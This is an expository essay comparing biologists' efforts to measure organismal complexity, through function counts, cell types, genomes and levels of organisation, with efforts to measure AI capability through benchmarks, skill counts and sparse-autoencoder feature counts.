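# Measuring the growth of general capability in AI systems: what biology's attempts to measure complexity can teach

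## What it means for an organism or an AI system to be more capable

The capability of an organism or a machine is what it can reliably do under suitable conditions. Biologists have tried for more than a century to measure how organisms differ in capability, usually under the heading of complexity. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) now want a similar measure for the systems they test. In *Functional Complexity in Organisms* (2000), the zoologist Daniel McShea illustrated the difficulty by comparing a cat with a clam. The cat seems to have a wider range of abilities, but McShea asked how anyone would demonstrate it. No biologist had listed the functions of any organism, and there was no reliable method for doing so. People may overlook many of a clam's functions because they know their own way of life best. McShea was less sure about other pairs, such as whether a squirrel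 can do more than a squid, or an otter more than an octopus.

### Counting functions

McShea defined functional complexity as the number of different functions an organism performs. By this definition, a cell with 100 mitochondria, the structures that supply it with energy, has no more functions than an otherwise identical cell with ten.

Philosophers of biology use the word "function" in two senses. In the first, historical sense, a trait's function is the task for which natural selection favoured it. In the second, it is whatever the trait now contributes to some capacity of the organism, regardless of history. If feathers first spread because they kept animals warm, and only later helped them glide, gliding was at first a function only in the second sense.

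McShea adopted the historical sense, whose advantage is that nature, not the observer, determines what counts as a function. Its drawback is that nobody knows the full selective history of any species, so McShea had to use tools for a clear illustration. A Swiss Army knife has more functions than an ordinary screwdriver, and the list of functions for each is trustworthy because engineers designed the tool to perform them.

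Even with a complete history, counting functions would be difficult. Black bears can climb trees, and selection may well have favoured the ability, but grey squirrels climb better. Counting climbing as one function for each animal would miss this difference, so McShea suggested that a proper measure would weight each function by how well the animal performs it. Functions can also overlap. Feeding and moving about count as two functions in a primate because it does them more or less independently. But a baleen whale filters its food from the water by swimming forward, and McShea reasoned that its feeding and propulsion together should count as more than one function but fewer than two. A formal treatment would then have to use a quantity of function that need not be a whole number.

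Anyone counting an organism's functions must also choose the level at which to count. Limb movements propel the whole animal, muscle contractions move the limb, and fibrils inside the muscle help produce the contractions. Counting at every level would be an enormous task, so McShea proposed counting only functions that directly affect the performance of the whole organism. Circulation would count, for example, but the contribution of one small blood vessel would not, because the circulation usually keeps working when that vessel is blocked.

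The last difficulty is deciding where one function ends and another begins. An observer could count chewing as one function or split it into chewing plants and chewing insects. McShea replied that selection determines the boundary. If some inherited features of the teeth affected the chewing of plants, others independently affected the crushing of insects, and selection acted on both, then the animal has two functions. This answers the question in principle, but applying it requires a history of selection that nobody has.

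### Structure without function

Because functions are so hard to count, biologists have mostly counted structures. McShea defined a "part" as a set of components that are tightly connected to one another and partly isolated from their surroundings. This definition doesn't require a part to do anything useful. A rock, for example, is a part, and it acquires a function, at least for a while, when somebody grinds corn with it.

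Structural complexity has two forms. Horizontal complexity is the number of kinds of parts at one level of organisation, such as the number of cell types in an animal. Vertical complexity is the number of levels of parts nested within wholes, so an animal built of cells stands one level above a free-living single cell. An organism may rank high on one and low on the other, and neither is a count of what it can do.

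Some structural evidence favors the cat. McShea cites a 1975 estimate that anatomists use about 1,000 terms for mammals and about 300 for clams. Dividing by the number of genera in each group, to allow for their diversity, gives 0.33 terms per genus for mammals and 0.09 for clams. Mammals may have more terms partly because anatomists have studied them more closely. Linking these figures to ability requires a further argument, which McShea supplied with a model that predicts that the number of parts will rise with the number of functions.

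### Benchmarks and why they saturate

Among AI systems, researchers most want to track the general capability of large language models. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, and people use them for anything from translation to programming. Researchers compare them mainly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MATH, for example, consists of 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly.

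The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a benchmark as a particular decision about what counts as success at an activity, turned into a dataset and a metric. Fixing that decision lets different laboratories compare results over the years. It also leaves a gap between the capability that the benchmark covers and the one that matters to users, and most capabilities have no benchmark. The field also has no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Evaluators of AI therefore lack much the same thing that McShea lacked for the cat and the clam.

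A benchmark saturates when the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. A climbing test that recorded only whether an animal reached the first branch would saturate, because a bear and a squirrel would both get full marks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) consider a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score achievable in practice. If only the first condition holds, they call this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

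They measured saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The standard error is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The index equals 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks they examined, 29 reached 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation.

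That figure depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They treated each test as though it contained only the square root of its actual number of questions, so that a few huge tests would not dominate. For a benchmark of 10,000 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88%, the index is about 0.8 under this rule but practically zero if all 10,000 questions are counted. When they repeated the analysis with full test sizes, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so a cluster of equally poor scores raises it as well. The result is therefore better evidence that the top models score close together on many benchmarks than that models have mastered half of them.

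Of the benchmarks released more than five years earlier, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those from the previous two years, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks kept them secret. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not bad in itself, since it may mean that models can now do the task. But it is a problem for tracking growth, because the score stops rising even if the models keep improving.

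### Capability and performance

Performance is what a system did on a particular test on a particular occasion, and it can fall short of capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. Kevin makes mistakes when he is distracted or the room is badly lit, but he still has the ability. Similarly, a language model's scores often rise when the tester adds a few worked examples to the prompt (the text that the model receives) or asks for step-by-step reasoning, although the model itself has not changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the false-belief test, a psychological test of whether someone grasps that another person can be mistaken. A model may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers still show the competence.

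Performance can also exceed capability. Kevin may have seen all the vases before and memorised their labels, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Harding and Sharadin give the real example of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

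Their definition aims to handle both kinds of error. A model has a capability if, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". They say a model "tries" to add two numbers when adding is the best explanation of its output, without attributing a will to it. They suggest testing this by making small changes to the input. If a model is adding 23 and 34, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and should stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model that a user has told to reply "57" to everything gives the correct sum of 23 and 34, but it also gives 57 for 24 and 34, so it was not adding. An evaluator discards the answers that fail this check, measures the success rate among the rest, and repeats the process under several sets of background conditions.

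The check does not suit every task. In translation, almost any change to the input alters the correct output, so there are few irrelevant changes to try. A model that "tries" on only a handful of questions also provides little evidence. Proving that a capability is absent is harder still, because it requires ruling out every set of conditions that might bring it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this as a practical worry about dangerous tasks, since results depend so much on the prompt and the examples chosen.

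The word "reliably" also needs care. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes tasks that a model can no longer do from tasks that it does on only some attempts. A single pass rate combines these two losses. Suppose a tester sets ten tasks and allows four attempts at each. One model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves six tasks on three of the four attempts, three tasks on two attempts, and the last task on none. Both have a pass rate of 60%, but the second model can do more of the tasks, though none reliably. McShea's comparison of a bear and a squirrel raises a related problem, but the animals differ in how well they climb.

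### Degrees, scales and totals

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a system either has a capability or lacks it, whereas "more capable" implies degrees. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) allows for degrees by treating a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass that never breaks is still fragile, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding the force that would break it. By the same reasoning, a tester should vary the demands of a task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and record how the probability of success changes.

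An average score on a benchmark does not do this. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea without a theory of heat. In their example, someone dips eight makeshift indicators into the tea, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, finds that five respond, and announces a temperature of 62.5%. The number goes up with hotter tea, but it also depends on which indicators were used and is meaningless for temperatures outside their range.

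Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the assumptions behind AI tests, add that asking more questions in the same style will not cancel systematic errors in an AI model's average score. Averaging treats each observed score as true ability plus random error, which cancels out over many questions. But the errors of AI models often shift systematically with the phrasing of a question, the model's settings or the surrounding text.

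What anyone may conclude from a number also depends on its type of scale:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. The runner who finished first beat the runner who finished second, perhaps by a second and perhaps by a minute.
- An interval scale has equal steps. On the Celsius scale the step from 10 to 15 degrees equals the step from 20 to 25, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero point is a convention.
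- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Four kilograms of flour is twice as much as two.

An ordinal scale is enough to show that one model is more capable than another. A claim that progress has sped up requires a scale with equal steps, and a claim that capability has doubled also requires a true zero. The percentage of correct answers has both as a count of answers, but it may be only ordinal as a measure of mathematical ability, because the gain from 45% to 55% may not equal the gain from 85% to 95%. A count of an organism's functions has the same weakness if the functions are not equal units, and the example of the whale suggests that they are not. Merging benchmarks into a single score, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, does not by itself solve this problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates one capability score per model, acknowledges that the meaning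 of a score of 3 is unclear.

Capability has accumulated, rather than merely risen, if each successive system keeps most of what earlier ones could do and adds to it. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) call intelligence in living things cumulative. They use cooking to illustrate how one innovation makes others possible, since the products of early recipes, such as bread and yogurt, become ingredients in later ones. A score on one test cannot show whether capability has accumulated. Two successive models may each answer 80 of the same 100 questions correctly, even if the later model fails as many as 20 that the earlier one got right and correctly answers 20 that the earlier one got wrong. The score also leaves out any abilities that the test does not cover.

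### Where the comparison breaks down

Biologists already compare animals that have little in common. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026), a proposal for evaluating awareness in artificial systems, uses the example of crows and octopuses, along with their relatives. The two groups differ so much in their bodies, social lives and the dangers they face that the same test would not suit both, but it may still be possible to compare their abilities. AI models differ from animals even more than these groups differ from each other, because people design and train them.

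This removes McShea's standard for what counts as a function, which was based on natural selection. For a purpose-built machine, such as a Swiss Army knife, the designer's intentions can replace natural selection, and Meertens and colleagues describe artificial systems as products built to meet specified demands. A general-purpose language model fits that description poorly, because its developers do not work from a finished list of functions and its users keep finding new ones. The sense of "function" that carries over best is therefore what a thing contributes now, which McShea set aside.

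AI models also do not reproduce. Animals inherit their traits from their parents, but a developer may train a new model from scratch, with different data and a different design, and sell it under the old name. Testers therefore have to check whether an ability has survived from one model to the next. They must also decide what to test, since a model usually reaches its users with added instructions, filters and software tools. Harding and Sharadin count only the trained network as the model. Voudouris and colleagues accept other choices if the tester states them, and warn against confusing the fragility of a glass with that of a glass in a protective box.

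People also choose the tests. Voudouris and colleagues observe that benchmarks generally need questions that people can write and answers that people already know. This limits what benchmarks can show about systems that outperform people, except in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Developers also know the established benchmarks and can optimise their systems for them. Akhtar and colleagues think such repeated optimisation may explain why scores bunch together on older tests, though their data cannot establish the cause. Biologists' counts do not have this problem, because organisms do not evolve in response to what biologists choose to count.

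## Counting different parts

Biologists who count structures instead of functions have counted genes, cell types, anatomical traits and developmental pathways. Duclos, Hendrikse and Jamniczky (2019) observe in *Investigating the evolution and development of biological complexity* that all these approaches define complexity as a number of parts. Such a count is a measurable proxy for capability, and it works only if organisms with more kinds of parts also tend to perform more functions.

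### Cell types

Biologists most often count cell types, such as muscle cells and skin cells. In 1988 the biologist John Tyler Bonner used this count as a proxy for the number of functions inside the body. As McShea recounts, Bonner thought that selection for efficiency should favour a greater division of labour within organisms, and so more internal functions. Every animal also has cells with clear boundaries, so biologists can use the same count for a sponge and a monkey.

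Valentine, Collins and Meyer (1994), in *Morphological complexity increase in metazoans*, compared animal body plans by their number of cell types. Their counts run from four for placozoans, which are tiny flat sea animals, to more than 200 for hominids, the family that includes humans. They estimated that the maximum has risen by about one cell type every three million years. *The calculation of information and organismal complexity* (2010) cites 12 types for sponges and 27 for the roundworm *C. elegans*, and *Protein Family Expansions and Biological Complexity* (2006) gives about 30 or fewer for vascular plants and 170 for vertebrates.

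The number of cell types rises with body size, but much more slowly. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* (2020) plotted cell types against total cells on logarithmic axes and found a slope of 0.11, which means a species with ten times as many cells has only about 29% more cell types on average. Biologists still use the measure, for example in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* (2024).

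### Why parts should track functions

McShea objected that nobody had shown that the number of parts tracks the number of functions. Functions might cut across parts, as the fight-or-flight response seems to when it spreads through the whole body. He therefore argued for the link in a 2000 paper.

The components that perform a function must be coordinated. When a mammal chews, its jaw muscles, nerves and bones must act in a set order, so they have to interact strongly. They must also be partly isolated from the legs if the animal is to eat while walking. McShea imagined a bird whose wing convulsed every time its beak closed on an insect. Natural selection should remove such interference, and so should tend to gather each function into what McShea calls a part, a tightly connected and partly isolated set of components.

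One part can still serve several functions. A freshwater mollusc's shell may serve at once as armour, ballast and a store of calcium. McShea explained when such sharing works by describing each function as a cycle of states that its components pass through. In chewing, for instance, the lower jaw moves through positions that pierce, shear and then grind the food. Two functions can share a component if they require it to be in the same state at the same time, or if one state suits both. The shell can serve all three functions because each requires it only to stay as it is.

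Longer cycles and more shared components make conflict more likely, and McShea expected the chance of a successful overlap to fall exponentially. Suppose a component has three possible states, and two functions each require it to follow a random sequence of four states. The sequences will match at every step in one case out of 81. If the functions share two such components, the chance is one in 6,561.

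This argument applies only when the component serves more than one function at the same time. People use the windpipe for both breathing and speaking, but McShea regarded this as time-sharing, since they do not ordinarily do both at once.

If overlap is difficult, few parts will have many functions, and selection should limit the number of parts with none. The number of functions per part will then vary little, so an organism with more parts should have more functions. In organisms with very many parts, this relationship could hold even if the number of functions per part varied widely, because the differences would average out. The argument about overlap therefore matters most for organisms with few parts.

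### A model with random assignment

McShea also considered what would happen if functions were assigned to parts at random. Suppose an organism has N parts and F functions, and each function uses each part with probability p. The number of functions that use a given part then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in F tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is Fp and its variance is Fp(1 − p).

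For a given F, the variance is greatest when p is 0.5. With nine functions, the mean is then 4.5 and the variance 2.25. Of the 512 equally likely ways to assign the functions to a part, 466 give it three or more, so about 91% of parts would have at least three. McShea argues that high variance brings heavy overlap, which selection should prevent. If p is only 0.1, the variance drops to 0.81 and about 5% of parts have three or more functions. But 39% of parts would have no function, which selection should also oppose.

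In this model, part counts track function counts only if the average number of functions per part and the average number of parts per function are both similar across the organisms compared. The second average matters because adding up the functions in every part counts a function once for each part it uses, so the total must be divided by the average number of parts per function to give the number of different functions. McShea noted that he was assuming a shared distribution of functions among parts, and thought this was most likely to hold for closely related animals with similar bodies. His argument is therefore weakest for the comparison he began with, between a cat and a clam, which are not closely related and have very different bodies.

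McShea had only preliminary evidence. He reasoned that a free-living cell should need more functions than a cell inside a body, because the body takes over many tasks. In a small sample, free-living cells had more visible parts, and the difference was statistically significant. The result fits the model, but nobody had counted the functions of either kind of cell.

Social insects offer a possible counterexample. In 1978 George Oster and Edward O. Wilson modelled the number of castes in a colony as proportional to the logarithm of the number of tasks. If parts followed the same rule, an organism that went from 10 functions to 100 would only double its number of parts. McShea replied that workers mostly do one task at a time, so this is another case of time-sharing. He still called for considerable scepticism until someone had tested the link properly.

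### Number, differentiation and irregularity

Even without the problem of function, one number may not describe structure well. In *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’*, Rock and Wills (2025) place each organism on three axes: how many parts it has, how much the parts differ, and how irregular the differences are. They base all three on how much information it takes to describe the parts. Ten identical segments need less description than ten different ones, and evenly spaced differences need less than uneven ones.

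They first applied the method to trilobites, extinct sea animals with segmented bodies. They measured the widths of the central and side lobes of 385 segments in drawings of 36 genera, and plotted each segment as a point on a graph. They calculated an animal's differentiation by adding the variances of its points along the two axes. For irregularity, they took the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours and divided the standard deviation of those distances by their mean.

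The axes gave different rankings. *Nepea* had more segments than *Megapharanaspis*, and its segments differed from one another more irregularly, but those of *Megapharanaspis* differed by more overall. Neither animal is more complex overall unless somebody decides how much each axis should count.

The second example treats an ant colony as a single organism whose parts are its males, queens and types of worker. Rock and Wills compared the head shapes of 225 such forms from 64 species. A species with one type of worker has three parts, one with two types has four, and one with three types has five. Species with more parts mostly lived in larger colonies, often of more than 1,000 ants. But the greatest degree of differentiation in head shape fell as the number of parts rose, and the forms also became more evenly spaced. This may be because the analysis removed size differences, which are important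 among worker ants.

Rock and Wills offer both examples as proofs of concept. The trilobite drawings are idealised, and the axes measure structure but not function. Still, the examples show that a count of parts can miss differences that might matter for capability. The brain is a clearer case. Rock and Wills point out that the brains of all four-limbed vertebrates have the same basic components, yet a human has well over a thousand times as many neurons as a shrew, a difference that counting the kinds of component would miss.

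### Genomes

Counting genes or DNA seems more objective because it does not depend on an anatomist's judgment. But the amount of DNA in a cell does not track how complex an organism appears, which biologists call the C-value paradox. According to *Genome Size Variation across a Cypriot Fabeae Tribe Germplasm Collection* (2023), the flowering plant *Paris japonica* has 148.9 billion base pairs, the units of DNA, in the nucleus of a reproductive cell, which holds half the chromosomes of an ordinary cell. A human reproductive cell has about 3.2 billion, half of the 6.4 billion that *Efforts to Minimise the Bacterial Genome as a Free-Living Growing System* (2023) gives for an ordinary cell, so the plant has more than 46 times as much DNA per cell as a human. Much of the variation in DNA content comes from repeated sequences.

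Counting only genes does not solve the problem. Humans have about 20,000 genes and the roundworm *C. elegans* has 19,700, according to *The Primary Role of Noncoding RNA in the Pathogenesis of Cancer* (2025). *Two genomic paths to the evolution of complexity in bodyplans* (Valentine, 2000) found little correlation between gene number and anatomical complexity among invertebrates. One reason is that cells can make several products from one gene. Another, which *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity* (2023) also mentions, is that some lineages have duplicated their whole genome, which adds copies of genes without immediately adding new kinds. Both counts have other uses, but ranking organisms by genome size would put a woodland plant far above any mammal.

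### How many cell types are there?

Counting cell types avoids the paradox, but the count depends on how finely biologists divide them. Valentine's figure of just over 210 for higher mammals rests on what his *Early metazoan evolution and the concept of progress* calls "a lumper's definition". A more detailed list from 2006 has roughly twice as many for the adult human body, with 411 types, including 145 types of neuron. *The human cell count and size distribution* (2023) also uses about 400 major types.

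Newer methods give far higher counts of cell types. Researchers measure which genes are active in each of many thousands of cells, and a computer groups cells with similar patterns into clusters. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reported more than 3,300 cell types in the human brain alone, and the Allen Institute's *What makes us human?* (2023) announced more than 3,000. The atlas behind these reports sorted over three million cells from three donors into 461 clusters, then divided those into 3,313 subclusters. Its makers described the finer division as less robust. The differences between subclusters are much smaller than those between the 411 types on the older list, so the larger figure does not correct that list.

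Mouse brains show how much the level matters. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (2023) reports four nested levels:

| Level of division | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coarsest | 34 | 31 |
| Second | 338 | 461 |
| Third | 1,201 | not given |
| Finest | 5,322 | 3,313 |

Part of the difficulty is that the levels in the two atlases do not correspond exactly. The mouse has more types than the human at the coarsest level, fewer at the second and many more at the finest. Another mouse study, *A global view of aging and Alzheimer's pathogenesis-associated cell population dynamics* (2023), found only 359 subclusters.

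The software cannot determine the right level. *Optimization of clustering parameters for single-cell RNA analysis using intrinsic goodness metrics* (2025) explains that raising the resolution setting increases the number of clusters, and that too high a setting splits cells for no biological reason. When clusters do not match traditional types, some researchers merge or split them until they do, while others treat the clusters as primary, according to *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2026). *Why isn’t each cell its own cell type?* (2022) notes that biologists still disagree about whether every cluster is a cell type.

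Comparisons could still be useful if biologists divided the cells of every species equally finely, because the order of the species may be informative even though the totals are not. The brain atlases give a different reason to doubt that order. Axios reported that the brain stem and hypothalamus, which help control basic bodily functions, have many more types of neuron than the cerebral cortex. The Allen Institute described studies in which humans, chimpanzees and gorillas had the same basic brain cell types but differed in how those cells used genes, including many genes involved in connections between neurons. Ed Lein, one of the researchers, suggested that evolution could increase cognitive ability by wiring the same kinds of cells differently, which would leave the number of cell types unchanged.

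### Counting skills in language models

Researchers have tried similar counts on language models, counting the skills that the models show in their output and the features inside them. A skill is closer to one of McShea's functions than to a part, but anyone who counts skills must also choose how finely to divide them.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 topics. They chose several skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write a short text on that topic using all of those skills. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, so the model is unlikely to have seen most combinations during training. GPT-4, then one of the leading models, performed reasonably well with five skills. The researchers took this as evidence that the model could do more than repeat patterns from its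 training text.

However, the number of combinations is a poor measure of how much a model can do. Adding one more skill to the list would create about four million new sets of five without changing the model. The combinations are also not separate achievements. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) trained smaller models on texts that combined two or three skills. The models also became better at combining four or five skills, and at combining skills left out of the training texts. Much of the success on millions of combinations may therefore come from one general ability to combine skills.

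*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses skill counts to explain why larger models predict text better. It assumes that a network learns discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the most frequently useful. It also assumes that the kth quantum is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. After a network has learned n quanta, the remaining avoidable error is the sum of the later quanta's frequencies, which is roughly proportional to n^−α. Many separate, abrupt gains can therefore produce a smooth improvement in the average score.

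The relation between skills and error would also be far from linear. If α is 0.1, halving the avoidable error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many quanta. A small drop in error could then reflect a large increase in the number of skills.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed this pattern on an artificial task they built from separate subtasks. For real language models, they grouped predictions by how training on each one would change the network, and some of the groups looked like recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. But they had to choose the number of groups themselves, and other theories also predict smooth power laws. The scaling curve is therefore weak evidence for any particular number of skills.

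Later work by Michaud and other colleagues, *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), suggests that skills are not always separate units. On an artificial task, networks sometimes learned a narrow skill much faster when they also trained on the simpler skills it depends on. The paper also found that skills often did not sit in a distinct set of components that a researcher could keep while removing the rest. McShea's argument predicts at least some such separation.

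### Superposition

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number. Neurons are easy to count, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across shared neurons.

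Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store several features in fewer dimensions than features and then recover them. When all the features were usually active together, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network could store five, arranged like the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring points are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds about 31% of its strength to each neighbour. The network can remove that small false signal by ignoring weak values, but it is more likely to make a mistake if two features are active at once.

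McShea assumes that overlap is rare, but he makes an exception for functions that use the same part at different times. That exception covers much of the overlap here, although he was not writing about artificial networks. If two unrelated features are each active in 1% of texts, both are active in only one text out of 10,000. Because they are so rarely active together, they can share neurons, just as breathing and speaking can share a windpipe.

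Neuron counts nevertheless fail as a proxy for the number of features. McShea's approach works only if the organisms compared have similar numbers of functions per part, but the same two-dimensional network can store two features or five, depending on how often the features occur together. Two models with equal numbers of neurons may therefore represent very different numbers of features.

### Counting features with sparse autoencoders

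To separate features that share neurons, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activity of the first. It takes a list of neuron activities x and calculates a longer list f, in which most values should be zero. It then tries to rebuild x from f. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises activity in f, with λ setting how strongly. Each position in f corresponds to one pattern of neuron activity. Researchers then read the texts that activate a position most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

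In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a small language model with a layer of 512 neurons. Their main autoencoder had 4,096 positions, many of which were much easier to interpret than single neurons. But researchers choose the number of positions before training, and the features changed with that number. An autoencoder with 512 positions had one feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The one with 4,096 had three, including one that responded mainly to digits.

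*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) found the same thing on a much larger scale in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. A single feature for San Francisco in an autoencoder with about one million positions became two features in an autoencoder with four million, and eleven when there were 34 million. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of positions never became active in a sample of ten million fragments of text, which leaves roughly 12 million in use. Even this total was incomplete, since Claude could name all the London boroughs but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

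Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, showed that a larger autoencoder both finds new features and splits old ones. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction, which means it had missed information. Others were versions of features the smaller autoencoder already had, and could replace those features.

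They then trained another sparse autoencoder on the features to see whether these would break down further. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Small autoencoders therefore leave things out, and the features in large ones are not basic units. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a size to suit the task, as a biologist might choose a level of the mouse atlas.

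The features an autoencoder learns depend on the random numbers from which training begins, as well as on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only those numbers. In one case, with about 131,000 positions, runs shared only 30% of their features. The total can therefore stay the same while most of the features change, though some types of autoencoder gave more consistent results.

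*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why larger totals may mislead. Some properties vary continuously, like the direction of a compass needle. An autoencoder may reduce its error by using many positions to cover small stretches of one such property, without finding any rarer features. Michaud and colleagues leave open how often this happens in practice.

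### Could features be parts?

Counting features may still work even though counting neurons failed. McShea did not require a part to occupy its own region of space. He counted a telephone conference between scattered people as a part, and accepted that a pattern of nerve activity could be one. The components of different parts can even intermingle, as long as their interactions are specific enough. By this definition, features could be the parts, and a neuron could be a component that several features share.

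Some experiments support this reading. When Templeton and colleagues greatly strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affected the model's behaviour and was more than a label for certain texts. But to count as a part, a feature must also have strong internal connections and be partly isolated from other features.

The disagreement between autoencoders is harder to reconcile with McShea's view. He held that a system has a single correct division into parts and smaller parts at any given time scale. He also expected any one method to detect only a fraction of the parts, so the disagreement might come from the autoencoders and not from the models. Researchers can make the levels explicit by training small and large sets of features together, as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did in *Learning Multi-Level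 Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The smaller sets must work without the larger ones, which encourages them to keep general features while the larger sets add specific ones. Researchers still choose the sizes, but they can report a count for each level.

Other tests cast doubt on whether the features are real. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from known features. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. On activity from real models, partly random autoencoders scored almost as well on standard tests as fully trained ones.

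Even a reliable count of features would need to be linked to capability. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied autoencoders to language models whose internal settings were random, so the models could not do anything useful. On an automatic test, features from these models scored about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. An evaluator who counted interpretable features could give a model with no language ability much the same score as a working one.

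## Counting levels of organisation

Counts of cell types, like counts of features in a language model, depend on how finely a researcher divides the system. Counting levels of organisation depends less on that choice. An animal consists of cells, and its cells descend from a partnership between simpler cells, so a biologist can count these levels without deciding how many kinds of cell there are. The number of levels is called vertical complexity, and McShea (2001), in *The hierarchical structure of organisms*, built a scale for measuring it across the history of life.

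### McShea's scale

The scale counts the levels of smaller individuals that an organism contains. Bacteria and other prokaryotes, which are cells without a nucleus, are at the first level. Eukaryotic cells, such as amoebas, are at the second, because they arose when some prokaryotic cells began to live inside others. Multicellular individuals, such as clams and cats, are at the third level, and integrated colonies of such individuals are at the fourth. In some species of bryozoans, which are tiny aquatic animals that live attached to one another, certain members defend the colony while others feed it.

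| Level | Example | Approximate date in the fossil record |
|---|---|---:|
| Prokaryotic cell | Bacterium | 3.5 billion years ago |
| Eukaryotic cell | Amoeba | 1.9 billion years ago |
| Multicellular individual | Clam, cat | 600 million years ago |
| Integrated colony | Bryozoan | 480 million years ago |

These dates depend on which fossils survived and how palaeontologists interpret them. The third date also depends on what counts as multicellular. Simple multicellular algae left fossils more than a billion years ago, but large and varied multicellular life did not spread until about 600 million years ago.

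Four levels make a coarse scale, so McShea added intermediate grades for how far the units at the top have become a single individual. Cells that stay attached after dividing rank above a solitary cell. They rank higher if they also specialise, and higher still if groups of them form organs.

McShea found that the maximum level rose from the earliest known life until the early Phanerozoic, the present eon, which began about 540 million years ago. The maximum is the level of the most deeply nested organism alive at a given time, so it can rise while most organisms stay at the same level. Bacteria, for example, still vastly outnumber animals. A rising maximum also does not prove that lineages generally tend to move to higher levels, because life began at the lowest level and the first change could only be upward.

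McShea and Changizi (2003), in *Three puzzles in hierarchical evolution*, found that new levels arose faster and faster until the early Phanerozoic, after which the rise may have slowed or stopped. The rough dates in the table fit this pattern, with gaps of 1.6 billion, 1.3 billion and 120 million years. Some levels may have arisen out of order.

### What the number of levels leaves out

Levels have practical advantages over parts. They are few and discrete, and a step up means much the same in a plant as in an animal, since in both, individuals of one kind have combined into a larger individual. Biologists who disagree about whether a mouse brain has 338 or 5,322 cell types will still put the mouse at the same level.

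The scale also tracks body size, another large difference between organisms. Heim, Payne and colleagues (2017) found in *Hierarchical Complexity And The Size Limits Of Life* that both the average size and the range of sizes increase with each level. Two jumps in level, rather than trends within levels, account for most of the growth in body size over the history of life.

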